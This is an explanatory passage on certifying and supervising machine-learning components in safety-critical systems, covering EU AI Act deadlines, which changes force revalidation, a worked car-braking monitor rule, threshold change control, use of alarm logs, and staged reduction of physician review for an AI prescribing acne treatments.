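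**The EU AI Act** applies across industries and requires risk management, automatic event logs and human oversight for high-risk systems. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust, but does not prescribe a runtime monitor. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In aviation, the Act works through the sector's own rules, and EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal in response to the Act's requirements.

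### Changes that reopen the analysis

An assessor approves a particular version of a system under particular conditions. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) restricts its analysis of certification to components that finish learning before they enter service. If a component kept learning in service, the evidence would describe an earlier version.

Retraining causes the same problem in steps. With conventional software, engineers can often show that a change affects only certain functions and retest only those. Morikawa and Matsubara argue that nobody can do this for a neural network, so the team has to revalidate the whole system after any retraining. Other changes affect specific entries in the trace, and the trace shows which ones.

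| Change | What it puts in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | All measured results for the detector, alone or with the monitor | Full validation, including limits on the network's internal values |
| New camera | Match between the training images and the new ones | Full validation, and new limits on image quality |
| New lidar | Range, measurement error and delay | Threshold calculation and response tests |
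| New brakes or a heavier load | Deceleration and reaction time | Brake tests and threshold calculation |
| New city or type of road | The list of hazards | Hazard analysis for the new conditions, then every entry that changes |
| New threshold or time window | Numbers of missed hazards and false alarms | Runs on recordings, and checks for conflicts with other rules |

Changing a rule can look harmless because the new rule is often simple. For example, the team might replace the car's own speed v in the braking rule with the closing speed, to stop the car from braking behind every vehicle it follows.

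Now the vehicle ahead, 14 m away and also travelling at 50 km/h, brakes at 7 m/s². The closing speed builds up from zero, so the new rule fires only after about 1.0 s. With the reaction time of 0.3 s, the car travels 18 m before it begins to slow down and needs another 13.8 m to stop, or 31.8 m in all. It has only 27.8 m, which is the gap plus the braking distance of the vehicle ahead, so it hits that vehicle at about 27 km/h.

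A better version subtracts the braking distance of the vehicle ahead:

G(d − (0.3v + v²/14 − u²/14) > 5)

Here u is the speed of a vehicle ahead that is travelling in the same direction, and zero for anything else. At equal speeds the rule fires at 9.2 m, so it doesn't fire at a gap of 14 m. When the vehicle ahead brakes, the rule fires after about 0.35 s, and the car stops with 5 m to spare. The new rule also assumes that the vehicle ahead can't brake harder than 7 m/s², and this assumption has to go into the trace.

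No single person should be able to change a threshold. One workable division is for any engineer to propose a change, the owner of the hazard analysis to decide which entries it affects, and a separate team to repeat the tests. The National Academies recommend that the verification team be separate from those that write the requirements and build the system, and that it collect its own data. A fleet operator has an interest in fewer stops, so it should be able to make a rule stricter on its own, but not looser.

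Some thresholds have to vary, such as the amount of active insulin below which a pump may not cut the dose. For these, the manufacturer can ask the assessor to approve a procedure for setting the threshold instead of a fixed number. A change control plan might allow the manufacturer to refit the threshold for each patient from a set amount of data, provided the new value stays within fixed limits and passes a fixed test. A value outside the limits would need a new review.

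### Learning from alarms

Alarms show whether the assumptions in the trace still hold. EASA wants applicants to choose the measurements, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for this before the system enters service. The recordings must be detailed enough to establish when a deviation happened and how severe it was, and to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. EASA also suggests repeating the original safety assessment with data from operation to see whether the margin is shrinking. If the fleet's brakes respond in 0.35 s instead of 0.3 s, a car at 50 km/h travels another 0.7 m, which reduces the 5 m margin to 4.3 m.

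In FAME, each alarm record contains the rule's identifier and its text in plain English, the robustness value, the signals that led to the alarm and a suggested repair. An engineer can therefore trace an event on the road back to the hazard. Yang and Wang use such records to retrain the network on its failures and to correct rules that turn out to be too strict.

An alarm log contains only events that some rule detected, so a pedestrian whom the network labels as a statue may not appear in it. The team also needs other sources, such as near misses, complaints and driver takeovers. The National Academies describe a cycle in which developers who discover a new kind of object collect training and test data for it, retrain the perception system and adapt the vehicle's behaviour. The team should add a row to the FMEA at the same time, or the next version of the system may lose protection against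 that object.

### Loosening supervision in stages

A regulator can allow a learned component into service in stages while evidence is still limited. Suppose it lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

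The list works like a monitoring rule on the output. A program can check whether a drug is on it without information about the patient or the AI's reasoning, and even a wrong prescription can only be for one of a few creams and gels. But this check cannot detect that the patient has a different skin disease or is allergic to the cream. The physician has to catch those errors, and the physician's role changes at each stage. For the first 100 patients, the physician can stop a wrong prescription. After that, the review may not find the error until the patient is already using the drug.

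If the physician found no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, by the usual 95% confidence bound. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.6%, or about one in 170. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams, but not for a blood thinner.

A team using such a scheme should also decide in advance which findings send the system back to an earlier stage. If the developers retrain the model after the 450th patient, for example, those 450 reviews describe the old model, and the count should restart at one.
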